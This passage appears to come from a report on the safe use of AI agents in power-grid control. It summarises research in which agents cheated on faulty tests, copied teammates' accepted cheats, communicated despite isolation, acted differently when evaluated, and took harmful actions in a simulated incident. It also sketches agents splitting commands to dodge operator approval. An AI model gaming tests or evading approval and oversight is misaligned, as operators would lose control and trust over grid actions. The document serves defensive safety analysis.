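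For switches, the effect of opening one line depends on which others are open, so engineers cannot just add up megawatts. They can instead limit how many operations the agent may perform before an operator renews its permission, and simulate every combination up to that limit. In the earlier example of 60 switches, three commands on different switches give 273,760 combinations, which a computer could probably test overnight with a fast calculation. Ten commands give about 77 trillion, so nobody can fully test the permissions of an agent that is allowed ten operations.

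Existing rules could cover much of this. Reliability coordinators may already add combined losses to the contingency list, and they could treat all devices controlled by one model as a single contingency. NERC's cybersecurity standards also address the danger of shared control. For example, they apply stricter requirements to a system shared by several generating units at a plant if it could disrupt 1,500 megawatts or more within 15 minutes.

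Those requirements protect the system from intruders but do not limit how much power its legitimate software may command. The standards also mostly exclude distribution grids, where many 5-megawatt batteries connect. To list a model as a contingency, the coordinator would have to know which devices each model controls, and no standard described so far requires companies to report that. The N-1 principle is sound here, but someone has to redefine what counts as one element.

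### Updates, new prompts and memory

A relay runs one fixed program, but an agent's behaviour depends on its model, its prompt, the tools and documents it can use, and often a memory of earlier work. A change to any of these can leave an acceptance test out of date, even if all the surrounding software stays the same.

Xia's tests of Claude models show that the effect of a new prompt is hard to predict. Writing the checking procedure into the prompt did not reduce total violations when the phase records were wrong, but the results differed between models.

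| Model | Violations in 23 unsafe requests, without the procedure | With the procedure in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 | 2 |

Chance may explain some of these differences. Still, a company that tested the new prompt on Haiku and then upgraded to Sonnet would have had no reason to expect the same improvement.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems and forbade them to cheat on the tests that checked their code. With no teammates' work to copy, 4 of 68 agents cheated, but 30 of 68 did when the instructions added that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. The added sentence only described how the system worked, and most engineers would have considered it harmless.

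Model updates can have effects of similar size. Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation and found that the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. For two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the figure was about 30%. The newer models did better in this case, so a company that refuses all updates to keep its test results valid may keep a worse agent.

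Memory can change an agent's behaviour without anyone installing anything. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents solved two problems in the same conversation. Of those that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so starting afresh removed most of the effect.

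Companies already control changes to conventional software. For the more important control systems, NERC requires companies to record installed software versions, authorize any departure from that record, and check that security controls still work after the change. OSHA's process safety rule requires plants with large quantities of hazardous chemicals to review changes to technology, equipment and procedures before making them. The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which meets the same design specification as the old part.

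A company could use these procedures for an agent almost unchanged, provided it counts the prompt, tools, documents and memory as part of the configuration. It should also never treat a new model as a replacement in kind, even if the supplier describes it as a minor update with the same functions. NERC's check would not be sufficient, because an update can leave passwords and firewalls intact and still cause the agent to choose worse commands.

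An update can change every copy of an agent overnight. Human operators also change without being re-examined each morning, since they learn, get tired and hear new instructions at every shift. But they change one at a time, and colleagues who have known them for years may notice.

Repeating an agent's tests after an update is also much easier than re-examining a person, so companies have little excuse for skipping it. If an agent completes n independent test cases without an error, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A company needs about 300 error-free cases to show a rate below 1%, and 3,000 for a rate below 0.1%. At a minute per case, the first test takes five hours and the second just over two days, or less on several computers.

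However, the tests cover only situations that engineers thought of, and Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as that in the September report. ASD and its partners add that agents may behave differently during evaluations. In Anthropic's recreated incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because it was in fact simulated, the company is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

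It would help to run the new version in parallel with the old one for a period, with the same live data but no authority to act, while engineers compare the two versions' proposals. If the versions disagree on 3% of 1,000 proposals, engineers have 30 cases from real operation to study. Errors that both versions make will not show up as disagreements, so engineers still need the standard test cases.

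Memory needs a different approach. Daily retesting would be tedious, and an agent that remembers nothing loses useful knowledge, such as which breaker stuck last week. The simplest solution is probably to start each job with a fresh agent and a file of local facts that staff have approved, and to control changes to that file the way staff control changes to a program.

### Agents that copy one another

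Vaid mainly asked whether cheating spreads among agents that work together. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test required, although the instructions forbade this.

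In the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. The figures below come from several experiments, all with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agent's work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
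| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had examined it | 34% |

The reviewer in the last row approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so almost all those agents copied a cheat marked as rejected in the record. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Acceptance clearly encourages cheating, but agents can also find a working method in the record, and a later correction does not remove that method.

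Vaid then connected agents in networks of 256, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the round after its first cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the final share of cheaters was 12%. Warnings were less effective after the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate test, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the cheat was labelled as accepted, compared with 20% when it had no label.

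These results do not apply directly to control rooms. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, four-fifths of the agents ran on one model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The spread was also limited, as none of the 3,055 agents in the large networks cheated on a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that how models rank may depend on the task, since other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did.

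The mechanism could still arise on a grid. For example, 40 agents might each manage one substation and share a log of commands and results. Suppose one agent discovers that splitting a large change into small ones avoids operator approval, and the log marks each part "approved". The other agents read the log to learn what works, so they could all learn this loophole in the release check. This would also create the correlated errors described above, even if the agents ran on different models.

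The zone rules of IEC 62443 come closest to preventing this, but they would probably not stop it, because the company would have approved the shared log and the messages in it would be genuine. Human operators carry a similar risk when they pass on shortcuts in conversation. Supervisors and auditors limit this partly because people take weeks to adopt a habit, whereas agents could spread one in a few rounds of messages.

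If the N-1 check has to test the agents' commands in a common queue, the company cannot separate the agents completely, but it can limit what it shares with them. An agent has to take into account that line 7 will be out of service until four o'clock, but it doesn't need to see how another agent got permission to open the line. The shared record could list the resulting state of the grid and omit the commands, explanations and labels. Auditors would keep the full log where agents cannot read it.

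Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes tests the agents cannot see. For a grid, the release check would also apply conditions the agents do not know about, such as a limit on total changes per hour. Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record stops the spread, but deleting it would be an easy precaution.

Instructing agents not to communicate with one another may not stop them. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* describes an OpenAI test in which 1,200 agents were meant to be isolated from one another but found ways to communicate. A company should therefore check which files, logs and tools its agents can both read and write, because agents can pass messages through any of them.

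Agents can also disturb one another without breaking a rule. ASD and its partners mention instability among interacting agents, which has a simple form in voltage control. Three agents see that the voltage at a shared point is 1% too high, and each acts to lower it by 1%. The voltage ends up 2% too low, so each raises it by 2%, and it becomes 4% too high. If n agents each correct the whole error at the same moment, then

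next error = present error × (1 − n)

If two agents each correct the full voltage error at the same time, the error changes sign at every step but never shrinks, and with three agents it also doubles in size. Engineers prevent this in conventional controllers by giving each a fixed share of the correction or a different delay, and then testing the settings together. An agent that chooses the size and timing of its own actions may not keep to its share. It is safer to let only one agent control each voltage, or to have a conventional program divide the correction among the agents.

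### Testbeds for agents in OT

These failures are difficult to study on a working grid because an experiment that triggers one may cut off power to customers. In July 2026, the US Department of Energy released Stormbreaker, a testbed developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for evaluating language models and AI agents in critical infrastructure. Xia, who cites the announcement, also notes that red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail) has led teams of language models operating a simulated nuclear control room to lose critical safety functions.

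Tests of ordinary competence are more developed. PowerAgentBench, a set of power-system studies from Mylonas and colleagues, varies the operating conditions and scores agents with a hidden evaluator. According to Xia, the benchmark never gives agents corrupted data. An agent could therefore score well without showing how it behaves when its information is wrong.

A useful test of whether an agent works around its restrictions would give it a simulated grid overload that none of its permitted commands can fix. The correct response is to stop and call an operator. Testers could count the commands the agent tries after the first refusal and check whether it looks for another route to the equipment. Anthropic has added a similar exercise to its pre-release tests, a hacking task that can only be solved by going outside the permitted scope.

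Researchers could study correlated errors by giving 100 copies of an agent the same ambiguous notice and measuring the largest total change in power at any moment. Suppose each copy controls one battery and makes a mistake on 1% of days. If the copies fail independently, about one battery goes wrong each day. If they all fail together, nothing happens for 99 days on average, and then 100 batteries reverse at once and remove 1,000 megawatts. Both fleets have the same average error rate, so that measure would not show that only the second can use up most of the grid's reserves in a minute.
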